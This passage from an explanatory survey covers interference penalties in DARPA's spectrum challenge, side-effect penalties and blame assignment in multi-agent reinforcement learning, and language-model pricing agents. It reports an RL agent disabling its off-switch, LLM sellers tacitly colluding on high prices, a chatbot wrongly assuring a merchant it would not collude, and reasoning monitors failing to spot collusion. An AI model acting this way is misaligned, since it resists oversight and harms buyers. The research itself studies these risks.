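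By the last year, each match had five teams with ten radios each. One radio per team, the gateway, also had a wired connection to the other gateways. *SC2 CIL*, by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, explains that any message a team published over this connection reached all the others. Teams had to announce the times and frequencies they planned to use, and could add each transmitter's position and power. DARPA checked some of these announcements. But Shea (2020), a leader of the winning team, says in the slides *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* that a team scoring above a set threshold did not have to report its true score.

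The organisers provided no way to switch the messages off for every team, so nobody compared whole matches with and without them. One team, Zylinium, switched off the part of its own software that acted on them. The team's final report, *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (Embedded Intelligence Research, 2020), states that using the messages improved the networks' joint score far more than sensing the band alone. In a later small experiment, Stojadinovic and colleagues had pairs of radios pick channels with and without such announcements. The announcements raised combined throughput by 4% to 12%, with the largest gain when channels were scarce.

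### A score tied to the weakest team

According to the same report by Embedded Intelligence Research, a team could earn points each second for every data flow, such as a voice call or a file, that met its speed and delay requirements. A flow earned points only after meeting its requirements for a set number of seconds in a row, and missing them for one second restarted the count. If any team scored below a threshold in a given second, every team received the lowest team's score for that second.

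In a practice scenario described in Colosseum's *Qualification Scenarios*, each team could earn up to 70 points a second, the threshold was 35 and a flow had to hold for ten seconds. If four teams earn 60 points and the fifth earns 30, everyone gets 30 because the fifth is below the threshold. If the four give up some spectrum and drop to 55 while the fifth rises to 36, the four get 55 each and have no reason to help the fifth any further.

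Zylinium's radios followed this incentive closely. In one match they used 7 MHz of the 20 MHz band while the weakest team was struggling, expanded to 17 MHz whenever that team got above 75% of the threshold, and cut back again when it fell below that level.

*Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), by another competitor, concludes that no team could win simply by being greedy. That holds for a single match, but the tournament rules weakened this limit on greed in the last round, where a team's result depended on its rank within each match. Embedded Intelligence Research points out that a team that jammed all its rivals would at worst draw, so the last round rewarded aggression much more than earlier rounds did.

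### The passive incumbent

The worst-team rule protected only the competitors. The organisers built separate emulated victims of interference to represent outsiders, which *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed* (Yim, McKeever and Barcklow, 2019) describes. The passive incumbent represented a satellite ground station 30 km from the teams, whose operator had agreed to share its band as long as the teams' total interference stayed below a threshold. The FCC had suggested similarly measuring interference at the protected receiver in 2003 but never tried it.

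The station calculated the total as

P = 10 × log₁₀[(1/N) × Σᵢ (Iᵢ² + Qᵢ²)]

Iᵢ and Qᵢ are the two numbers a digital receiver records for each sample i of the incoming signal, and the sum of their squares is the power of that sample. N is the number of samples in one reporting interval. A station that takes 10 million samples a second and reports every tenth of a second averages the power of one million samples for each report. The result is in decibels relative to the strongest signal the receiver can record (dBFS), so readings are normally negative.

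Like the FCC's interference temperature, P is an average that hides short bursts and a total that doesn't show which team the energy came from.

The station sent two kinds of message with the same content. It sent reports frequently, so teams could use them as warnings and reduce power before losing points. A violation message meant that they were losing points. During a violation the threshold also became stricter, and teams had to stay below the stricter level for a set time before the normal threshold returned.

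Suppose the normal threshold is −60 dBFS, the strict one is −66 and the set time is five seconds. (These values are invented for illustration.) A violation might then run like this:

| Time | Reading | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −62 | −60 | Teams earn full points |
| 20 s | −58 | −60, then −66 | The violation and the penalty begin |
| 22 s | −62 | −66 | The violation continues at a level that was acceptable before |
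| 25 s | −67 | −66 | The five-second count starts |
| 27 s | −64 | −66 | The count is cancelled |
| 30 s | −67 | −66 | The count starts again |
| 35 s | −67 | −60 | The violation ends and the normal threshold returns |

The teams lost 15 seconds of points for two seconds above the normal threshold. Yim and colleagues say this was meant to make a violation harder to end than to avoid. With a single threshold, an optimizer would do best just below the limit and would lose little by crossing it occasionally. The stricter threshold for ending a violation gives it a reason to keep a margin below the limit, and that margin should grow with its uncertainty about what its rivals will do.

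### Who paid for a violation

The penalty applied to every team. Camelo, Mennes and colleagues write in *An AI-based Incumbent Protection System for Collaborative Intelligent Radio Networks* that if the incumbent reported harm in some period, the networks got no points for that period. Yim and colleagues write that points were deducted but don't give an amount. Neither account mentions an attempt to find the team at fault.

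A collective penalty still deters a team from causing a violation, because that team loses points along with everyone else. But it doesn't protect a careful team from a careless one, and it doesn't specify who should cut back. The teams handled that decision in different ways.

Purdue University's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020) describes a network that used the other teams' messages to count the radios whose signals reached the incumbent. It then lowered the power of its own interfering radios in proportion to the excess, assuming the other teams would do the same. If five teams contribute equally to interference that is 2 dB over the limit, the total returns to the limit when all five cut their power by 2 dB, but falls by only 0.3 dB when just one does.

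Other teams used the announced positions and powers to estimate how strongly rivals' signals would reach their own radios. A referee could have used the same calculation to estimate each team's share of the interference at an incumbent whose position was known. The estimates would have depended on accurate announcements, and a team facing an individual penalty would have had a reason to understate its power.

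Zylinium made no estimate of its share. After any violation report, whoever had caused it, nine of its ten radios stopped transmitting and the tenth sent only short coordination messages until the violation ended. This was generous but did little on its own, because silencing one of five equal teams lowers the total by only 1 dB. In the example above, the total has to fall from −58 to −66, and even if four teams went silent, the fifth at full power would hold it at −65. The strict threshold can therefore be met only if all five teams cut back, and a single faulty network can keep all five scores at zero.

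A team that went silent also scored nothing after the violation ended until its flows completed a new ten-second count. Under the worst-team rule, every other team scored nothing during that time too. In the example, the 15 lost seconds would become 25.

The deterrent also depends on teams caring about their points, and in the last round only rank counted. Taking the same seconds away from all five teams leaves their order unchanged. A trailing team could benefit from a violation, because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. In the knockout rounds, the five teams in a spoiled match still lost ground to teams in other matches. This problem follows from the rules, but it may never have arisen in practice. RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* describes five scenarios from the day of the final, and none of them centres on an incumbent.

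### The active incumbent

The active incumbent was DARPA's version of the airport weather radars that 5 GHz devices had failed to detect. Yim and colleagues ask whether the competitors could do better than those devices. The emulated radar transmitted in an unannounced repeating pattern, so teams had to work out the pattern and transmit in the gaps.

The radar took two power readings and did not process any echoes. One reading measured its own transmissions with the teams' signals removed, and the other measured the teams' signals with the radar's removed. A violation occurred only if the first reading showed that the radar was transmitting and the second was above the threshold. There was only one threshold, and it did not tighten.

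Yim and colleagues say the first condition was meant to let teams use the time the radar left free. It also makes physical sense, because when a radar is sending no pulses, there are no echoes for interference to mask. The same rule would be wrong if applied to the short gaps between pulses, because a real radar listens for echoes then. The emulated radar avoided this problem because its active periods were long compared with the spacing of its pulses. In the test signal that Yim and colleagues show, the pulses are a millisecond apart, so an active period of a tenth of a second would include about a hundred pulses and the gaps between them.

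Zylinium's engineers worked out the radar's pattern from the incumbent's reports, after noticing that the interference-to-noise ratio in them was exactly −12 dB whenever the radar was off. In one match the pattern repeated every six seconds and left about two and a half seconds free. All of Zylinium's radios received this schedule and followed it. The method occasionally failed when the emulated radar's software dropped samples and lost its regular timing.

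Camelo and colleagues, of team SCATTER, trained a neural network to recognise the radar's signal and added a second program to predict the radar's next transmissions. When rivals' signals hid the radar, the second program relied on the incumbent's reports. The team also suggests that a radio may keep transmitting during a violation if its detector shows with high confidence that it can't receive the radar's signal, because it then can't be the cause. Radar detection at 5 GHz uses the same reasoning, which is sound if the detector works. Under a collective penalty, the radio would still earn nothing for transmitting during the violation.

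### How well the incumbents fared

A preliminary event in December 2018 included a scenario with a satellite ground station. Each team competed first with a fixed 5 MHz of its own and then in an open band. To pass, a team had to do better in the open band than in its fixed band, and let the four other networks do the same. Six of the 15 teams passed, according to Hill (2018) in *Jammers, wildfires and malls*.

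GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize at the final in Los Angeles in October 2019 (DARPA, 2019). It beat MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt University researchers, by one point. Zylinium came third, and SCATTER was sixth of the ten finalists. DARPA's programme manager said the competitors had fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the band as current methods allow, which is a measure of capacity rather than protection.

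The evidence on protection comes mostly from single matches that the teams chose to show:

- SCATTER correctly predicted 98% of the radar's transmissions when it was alone with two radars, and 95% when three networks shared the band with one. Learning the pattern took about five seconds alone and up to 30 seconds in company.
- Zylinium ran five copies of its own network in the hardest radar scenario, and all five scored above the threshold.
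- Shea's slides show one match in which the radar was protected and another with the caption "Protection failed by another team".

Zylinium called its coexistence with both kinds of incumbent "flawless". Its example for the passive incumbent is a match in which three teams together slightly exceeded the limit, so "flawless" can only describe how Zylinium's own radios reacted. Five copies of one program are also much easier to coordinate than five rivals. Camelo and colleagues write that the contest showed sharing "with the guarantee of incumbent protection", which is hard to reconcile with Shea's second match. The evidence better supports Shea's conclusion that radios can protect both kinds of incumbent with acceptable efficiency.

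The radios also learned less than the contest's publicity suggested. GatorWings had trained a machine-learning algorithm to choose channels, but in the last few weeks its rivals changed their strategies too quickly for the algorithm to keep up. The team switched to rules written by hand. Engineers did much of the adapting between practice matches, by studying the logs and rewriting their software. Zylinium blamed its third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be. Shea lists "channels to jam" among the things GatorWings' radio could adapt, and concludes that the reward structure drives how radios share.

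### What the emulator made easy

The organisers checked the passive incumbent's receiver by feeding it signals of known strength, and swept a tone across the band to confirm that the receiver rejected everything outside its channel. The emulator could remove the radar's own signal entirely from the active incumbent's reading, whereas a real dish receives the wanted signal and the interference mixed together and must separate them. The incumbent's warnings also travelled by wire and always arrived.

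The challenge's incumbent had no interests, so it reported honestly. A real operator would gain from exaggerating its readings or asking for a lower threshold than it needs, and a military operator may not want to publish when and where it is listening. In 2021, NTIA proposed that federal users notify newcomers of nearby federal operations. These notices could replace the coastal sensors in the 3.5 GHz band, but they would depend on the incumbent's cooperation.

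Nobody disputed the threshold either, because the organisers could set it wherever they liked. One practice scenario set it at a level where the incumbent "should never complain". The emulated ground station had no customers and the radar had no storms to detect, so crossing the threshold was the only harm. The contest could therefore test whether competing networks keep a measurement below a cap, but not whether the measurement still tracks harm once the networks are trying to keep it there.

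### Work since the contest

Colosseum moved to Northeastern University, where researchers can still use it. Moerman and Seskar noted at the time, in *AI-Enabled Radios for Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, that prize winners were supposed to repeat their work outdoors at POWDER, a test bed in Salt Lake City. Seskar and Raychaudhuri, of Rutgers University, later adapted the contest's message system for COSMOS, a test bed that uses real transmissions.

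The closest work from 2026 addresses the limit on total interference but does not make rival learning radios compete. In *Cooperative Dynamic Spectrum Access for Cell-Free MISO Networks Using Spectrum Consumption Models* (2026), each receiver declares in a standard format how much total interference it can tolerate, and software checks whether a set of transmitters would be compatible with that receiver. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026) replaces the collective penalty with a targeted one, removing the largest contributor first when simulated operators together exceed an incumbent's limit. The paper does not prove that this is fair or that operators can't game it, and its limits are reference values that do not show that any real radar or aviation system would be protected.

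## Side-effect penalties and harm constraints in reinforcement learning

In the DARPA contest, the incumbent reported interference while the teams' radios were running. Researchers who train AI agents have mostly tried to build in protection earlier, by changing what an agent is rewarded for. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its *policy*, its rule for picking actions, to maximize the total reward. The agent loses no reward for damage that the reward leaves out, which researchers call a *side effect*.

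### An assistant and a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant that serves one person affects a bystander. In their simulated grid, the user and the bystander walk to goals that keep changing, and boxes can block their way. The assistant moves the boxes, and its reward depends only on the user.

The measure of harm is *empowerment*, roughly how much a person's next three actions determine what happens. The bystander's loss is

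D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over a run. The reference assistant acts at random.

Across 400 random layouts, how often the bystander lost empowerment depended on the assistant's abilities and objective. The highest and lowest rates both came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it was learning to infer the user's goal and help reach it, but in 27% when its objective was the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment objective already accounts for a bystander who moves at random, so freezing the bystander gains little.

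Whether the assistant counts as harmful also depends on the reference it is compared with. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner at the start, and the assistant learns to leave the box there because the user never needs that corner. The trained assistant counts as harmful when compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box, but not when compared with one that does nothing.

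### Penalties on what the agent can still do

Earlier researchers looked for a penalty that would work without a list of everything worth protecting. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent

reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure d, *relative reachability*, is

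d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from s to x, so d is the average loss of reachability across all states. Suppose a room has 20 possible states and a vase is intact in 10 of them. Breaking the vase puts those 10 out of reach, so d is 0.5. With β = 10, the penalty is 5 points, which outweighs a shortcut worth 2 points but not an omelette worth 50, even if breaking the eggs has the same d.

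Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- **The starting state.** The penalty then covers changes the agent didn't cause, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.
- **The state if the agent had never acted.** An agent that earned points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected them and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the comparison.
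- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This *stepwise* baseline avoided both problems. To catch delayed effects, the software has to simulate what follows from each state.

Even the stepwise baseline can fail to penalize harm that an agent causes. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent that spills coffee while driving receives no penalty for the spill, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

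Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their *attainable utility preservation* uses

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on an extra goal i if it took action a, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five prevented side effects in one test. With forward simulation, this penalty passed all five of the study's tests, while an earlier form of relative reachability passed three. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the baseline and to counting gains as well as losses.

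Both penalties measure what the agent itself can still do. If an agent locks a shared room and keeps the key, its own options barely change, but everyone else loses access to the room. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training networks to care for others, makes the same criticism. The FCC's simplest plan for interference temperature had a similar flaw, because each device would have measured it at its own antenna.

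### Counting other agents' welfare

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, used an estimate of how well others will do. The acting agent earns its own reward, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

V(s′) is the reward another agent can expect from s′ onwards, P(V) is the probability that this estimate is correct, and γ discounts later rewards. The weight α₂ is a "caring coefficient".

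This version has no baseline, so it rewards the agent for helping others as well as for not harming them. A second version replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses points for leaving others worse off than they started but gains none for making them better off. A third version uses only the lowest estimate. In one example, several other agents want to play with the same doll. Under the first version, the agent puts the doll near most of them. Under the second, it leaves the doll where it was because moving it would hurt one of them. Under the third, it places the doll so that the longest walk to reach it is shorter.

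In another test, two agents working at the same time needed one key, and each step cost a point. Here the first agent's reward included a share of the second agent's reward at every step:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 1/90 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key but saved the second agent 90, so a tiny weight was enough to make it do this. With a weight above 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first agent to the second without raising their total.

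The method is closer to an outcome limit than the other two penalties are. Like outcome limits in radio, it is difficult to apply because somebody must know what the third party stands to lose. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to obtain realistic estimates, and the other agents in their model follow fixed policies. Rewards on different scales are also hard to compare. If each party reported its own values, it would get more protection by exaggerating them.

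Yang and colleagues gave their assistant a reward that weighted the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and the method does not determine how much the user should give up. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests how much language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals, which reveals the weight their choices place on that harm.

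### The objection that penalties forbid useful change

A general penalty on change also discourages the changes people want. In the tests of attainable utility preservation, each test ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can no longer pursue any of the extra goals. Every Qᵢ then falls to zero, the penalty equals the scaling term, and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

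Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them, because a milder penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down loses nothing by disabling the switch, since it keeps options that it would otherwise have lost. In their test, the version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising gains gets in the way of desirable change.

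Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight automatically while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That rate is an average, so bad outcomes could still cluster, and the method presumably depends on someone reporting them. Manual tuning has a worse problem when a third party bears the harm, because the owner sees the agent become more useful as λ falls but may never see the damage. Similarly, operators of 5 GHz devices gained speed by turning off radar detection and never saw the radar's display.

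Krakovna and colleagues defend penalizing side effects over banning them outright because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, so an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette. This is reasonable when the eggs belong to the person who wants the omelette, but when the loss falls on a third party, the same rule lets a sufficiently profitable task justify any amount of harm.

It is better to identify the harm more precisely. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favors that could break an absent team's code. Penalizing the harm made cooperation safer, but partly because the agents cooperated less. Feedback that identified the code responsible for failed tests cut harmful favors from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the overall rate of favors rose from 77.5% to 87%. This approach requires a test that detects the harm. Software teams often have one, but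 the approach would not help villagers on a footpath, who have no such test.

### Three robots on one path

When several agents act at once, "if this agent had done nothing" is ambiguous, because the others might have carried on, stopped or reacted.

Suppose robots A, B and C each have to cross a grid once. They can cut across one soft square of a footpath or go around it, which takes A 2 extra steps, B 4 and C 6. Cutting across adds 2 units of wear, which bothers nobody by itself, so each robot has an allowance of 2 units. At 6 units the path closes to the villagers who walk on it, and their detours add 30 steps in all. The robots cut across in the order A, B, C. Each stays within its allowance, but the total wear reaches 6 units and the path closes.

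The harm attributed to each robot depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This robot alone, against no robots at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, against the other two without this one | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Just after this robot's crossing, against just before it | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal shares of the total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Testing each robot alone misses the harm, removing one robot at a time counts it three times, and the stepwise comparison puts all the blame on whichever robot comes last. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines an agent's marginal inefficiency much as in the second row, as how much better the group would have done if that agent alone had acted optimally. This measure can also drop to zero. If a fourth robot crosses, wear reaches 8 units, and removing any one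 of the four would still leave 6. The path stays closed in every comparison, so the measure attributes no harm to any robot.

The solution that adds the fewest steps is for A alone to go around, which adds 2. None of the four sets of penalties leads to it. The first set leaves the path closed. Penalties of 30 or 10 each send all three robots around, which adds 12 steps, and the stepwise penalty sends only C, whose detour is the longest.

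### Assigning blame

Equal blame also causes trouble in training. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe three robots carrying one load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward, but an equal penalty gives all three conflicting corrections and they get stuck. Their method calculates zᵢ, how strongly the size of the violation depends on robot i's action at each moment. Whenever the violation grows, robot i's share of the extra penalty is

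wᵢ = zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ

The total penalty stays the same. In simulated transport tasks, the robots completed the job safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as robots trained with other constrained methods. In traffic control, throughput was 50% to 68% higher.

To calculate zᵢ, the software needs a model of how each action changes everything that follows. Engineers can write one for a rigid load but can hardly do so for a market. Because zᵢ measures only the size of an agent's influence, a robot pushing the load away from the obstacle can receive a large share of the blame.

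Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, designed an earlier method, RECON, for robots that do no harm alone but do harm together. It works in four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty R for the harm their combined plans would do.
3. For each robot, a second program finds Rᵢ, the lowest joint penalty that robot could have achieved by changing only the relevant things it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries.
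4. Each robot receives a share of the penalty and plans again. Its task still comes first, and it reduces harm only where the task allows.

The shares come from

bᵢ = ½ × (R* + ε + R − Rᵢ)

blame for robot i = R × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ

where R* is the highest possible joint penalty and ε is a tiny constant. For the three robots on the path, R and R* are both 30 and every Rᵢ is 0, so each robot gets 10. If four robots cross, none can reopen the path alone, but the formula still gives each of them 7.5, so the harm no longer disappears from the accounts. The same R* term also puts blame on the innocent. If three robots cross and a fourth never goes near the path, the fourth gets 4.3 of the 30 points.

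Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated underwater robots near coral, kitchen robots near garbage bins, and warehouse robots whose large shelves block a corridor that people use. RECON reduced the joint penalty more than the alternatives, even when only half the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took about 4 minutes for the coral, 12 for the warehouse, and 205 for the kitchen.

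They also ran two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. The robots spent 40.33% of the time in harmful states when they ignored side effects and 10.33% with a version of RECON that also learned from hypothetical cases. With an adaptation of the "Be Considerate" reward, the figure rose to 46.83%, worse than with no protection, because dividing the penalty made each robot less cautious. The test was small, and the monitor had an accurate model of the harm from the start.

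For a third party, the order of priorities in step 4 may matter more than the formula. If the task allows no slack, robot A won't take even two extra steps to keep the path open. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order by putting the limit on harm first and having the agent pursue its own objective within that limit. Radio law ranks incumbents and newcomers in the same way.

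### A budget and a price

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a budget for harm instead of a fixed penalty. The agents maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit. In the usual method they train on

reward − λ × cost

The multiplier λ acts like the price on a shared radio cap, and the trainer adjusts it in the same way, using the measured harm. In the footpath example, setting λ between 1 and 2 steps per unit gives each crossing a penalty of between 2 and 4 steps. A then goes around while B and C cross, which meets the group budget of 4 units with the fewest extra steps.

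Researchers also set a separate budget for each agent, as in *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025). Separate budgets don't require measuring the total, but they have the weakness of any per-agent limit. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024), simulated rovers did better with a team budget than with separate budgets as their number grew. In more uncertain tasks, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of budget under the same training method.

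A common penalty can weigh more heavily on some agents than on others. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives each of N agents a share ρᵢ of the common penalty λ, so that agent i's penalty is N × λ × ρᵢ per unit of cost. The shares add up to 1, and equal shares give every agent the ordinary penalty λ. To choose the shares, the software copies the agents partway through training, trains the copies a little further and estimates how a change in the shares would affect total reward. It then discards the copies and continues training the original agents with the adjusted shares.

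They compared learned shares with equal ones on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agents | Limit on shared cost | Cost, equal shares | Cost, learned shares | Total reward, equal to learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings | 3 | 28.76 kWh | 28.44 | 28.73 | −16,870 to −14,510 |
| Managing stock, first limit | 400 | 20.35 million | 21.51 million | 21.30 million | −596.3 million to −591.4 million |
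| Managing stock, second limit | 400 | 32,690 | 27,710 | 28,680 | as above |
| Harvesting a common resource | 7 | 68 | 33.2 | 36.8 | 42.7 to 50.3 |
| Driving | 4 | 1 safety event per 1,000 steps | 1.017 | 0.890 | 49.7 to 64.3 |

Learned shares gave the highest average reward on all four, but protected less consistently. With 400 agents, every method exceeded the first limit. In the harvest task, the agents gained partly by causing more of the cost the budget allowed, which is worse for anyone who bears that cost.

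The building results come from three training runs with a standard deviation of 7.48 kWh. The average was only 0.03 kWh below the limit, so at least one run must have exceeded it. The results are also sensitive to settings. When Cao and colleagues halved the rate at which the shares change, reward fell to −20,670, worse than with equal shares, and the average cost exceeded the limit.

One trainer controlled all the buildings and could give the two that were overcooling a larger share. If rival owners ran the buildings, an owner with a large share would have a reason to contest that share.

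Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, tested tighter limits in simulated battles, where the penalty was for casualties on the agents' own side. Their agents practised mostly inside a learned simulator, but the penalty weight depended on casualties in real runs of the game. The agents suffered fewer casualties than those trained with two established methods in 23 of 24 comparisons with equal amounts of real experience. But no method met a limit of zero casualties, and theirs met only 5 of the 12 other limits. Raising the penalty weight was not a simple remedy, because at five times the level where casualties and reward count equally, the agents avoided combat and won no battles, much like the agent that never finishes when λ is above 1.

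### Guarantees during training and after it

A multiplier that starts too low allows excess harm while it rises, as does the price on a radio cap. *TRIDENT* (2026) points out that multipliers also oscillate before the policy becomes acceptable, and that agents routinely take unsafe actions in the meantime. It replaces the multiplier with a requirement that every update bring the policy closer to the safe region. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports keeping its agents within safety constraints even early in training. Safety during training matters most when agents learn around real people, since violations in a simulator hurt nobody.

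Guarantees about the result of training depend on strong assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that changing the shares leaves every binding cost exactly at its limit, but only if rewards and costs have convenient shapes and the agents reach equilibrium. Neural networks violate those conditions. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also needs an assumption to show that the priced problem is equivalent to the constrained one. Shmueli and Shperberg note that without such assumptions, even the best price can fail to produce the best policy within the budget. In *Distributed primal-dual algorithm*, training is expected to reach, at best, a point where small changes bring no further improvement.

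A limit on expected harm also allows bad runs as long as good ones balance them. Once training ends, the penalty weight normally stops adjusting. Suppose A has learned to go around the footpath while B and C cross, and then somebody else's robot starts crossing too. Wear reaches 6 units and the path closes, although the three original robots behave as they did in training. A *shield*, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, could stop the last crossing if it tracked the total wear and could block the new robot's actions.

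## Language-model agents in shared markets

In reinforcement learning, a trainer can add a penalty for harm to outsiders. A shop that uses a commercial language model to set its prices can rarely do this. It gives the model plain-English instructions about the shop's own profit. Buyers in that market are third parties, because none of the pricing agents works for them. Since 2024, researchers have measured how buyers, voters and readers fare when language-model agents compete for their money, votes or attention.

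### Sellers that settle on high prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price in a simulated market over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages. The researchers instructed them to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the rival.

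Each unit cost the firms 1. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price alone, was 1.47. The monopoly price, which an owner of both firms would have charged, was 1.92. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and the GPT-4 agents ended up above the competitive price under both. Prices came close to the monopoly price and sometimes passed it when the instructions stressed profit, and averaged 1.69 when the instructions included a note that a lower price usually sells more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices averaged 1.79.

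The proxy for harm in this experiment is the price above the competitive level. It understates what buyers lose. Economists measure buyers' benefit as the gap between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. In this market, with 100 potential customers and both firms charging p, that benefit is

25 × ln(1 + 2 × e^((2 − p)/0.25))

This gives buyers a benefit of about 72 at the competitive price and 43 at 1.79. The 22% price rise reduces their benefit by about 40%, partly because some of them stop buying.

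The agents set high prices partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases, so undercutting brought little lasting gain.

Inspecting one seller would not reveal any of this, because its instructions contain nothing improper and a price of 1.79 could be competitive for a firm with higher costs. A merchant who asks the model directly may even be falsely reassured. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

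### Telling the agents not to collude

An obvious remedy is to forbid collusion in the instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests this in the same kind of market with a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It measures collusion by profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

So Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist.

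| Instruction to both sellers | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| *Competitive benchmark* | 1.47 | 0 |
| *Monopoly benchmark* | 1.93 | 1 |

Adding the definition of a cartel to the agents' instructions almost eliminated collusion as measured by profit, but buyers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. The extra instructions had made the agents worse at business, so they set prices too high to maximize even their own profits. A regulator who watched only the sellers' profits would have counted this as a success. The uncertainty is large (±0.35 for the last Δ), and GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better, so the failure may occur mainly in small models, though the flaw in the profit measure doesn't depend on the model.

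Reading the agents' reasoning did not help detect collusion either. The experimenters altered the small model's internal activity to make it more or less competitive, which moved Δ from 0.01 to 0.78. Another language model read the written reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and a panel of seven such judges did no better.

### Rivals, information and messages

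The information an agent sees affects prices at least as much as its owner's instructions do. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 periods ended up pricing near cost. In further tests, hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history lowered prices the most, though the five runs of each test varied widely.

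In one of their runs, a language-model agent competed against a simple program that raised its price one step after a period with a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period, the agent matched the program's price exactly. Equal prices split the customers, so the program made a sale every period and kept raising its price, and the agent followed until both reached the highest allowed price in period 21. This was a single run, but it clearly shows how prices can rise to the maximum even though the program is harmless on its own and matching a rival's price is ordinary business.

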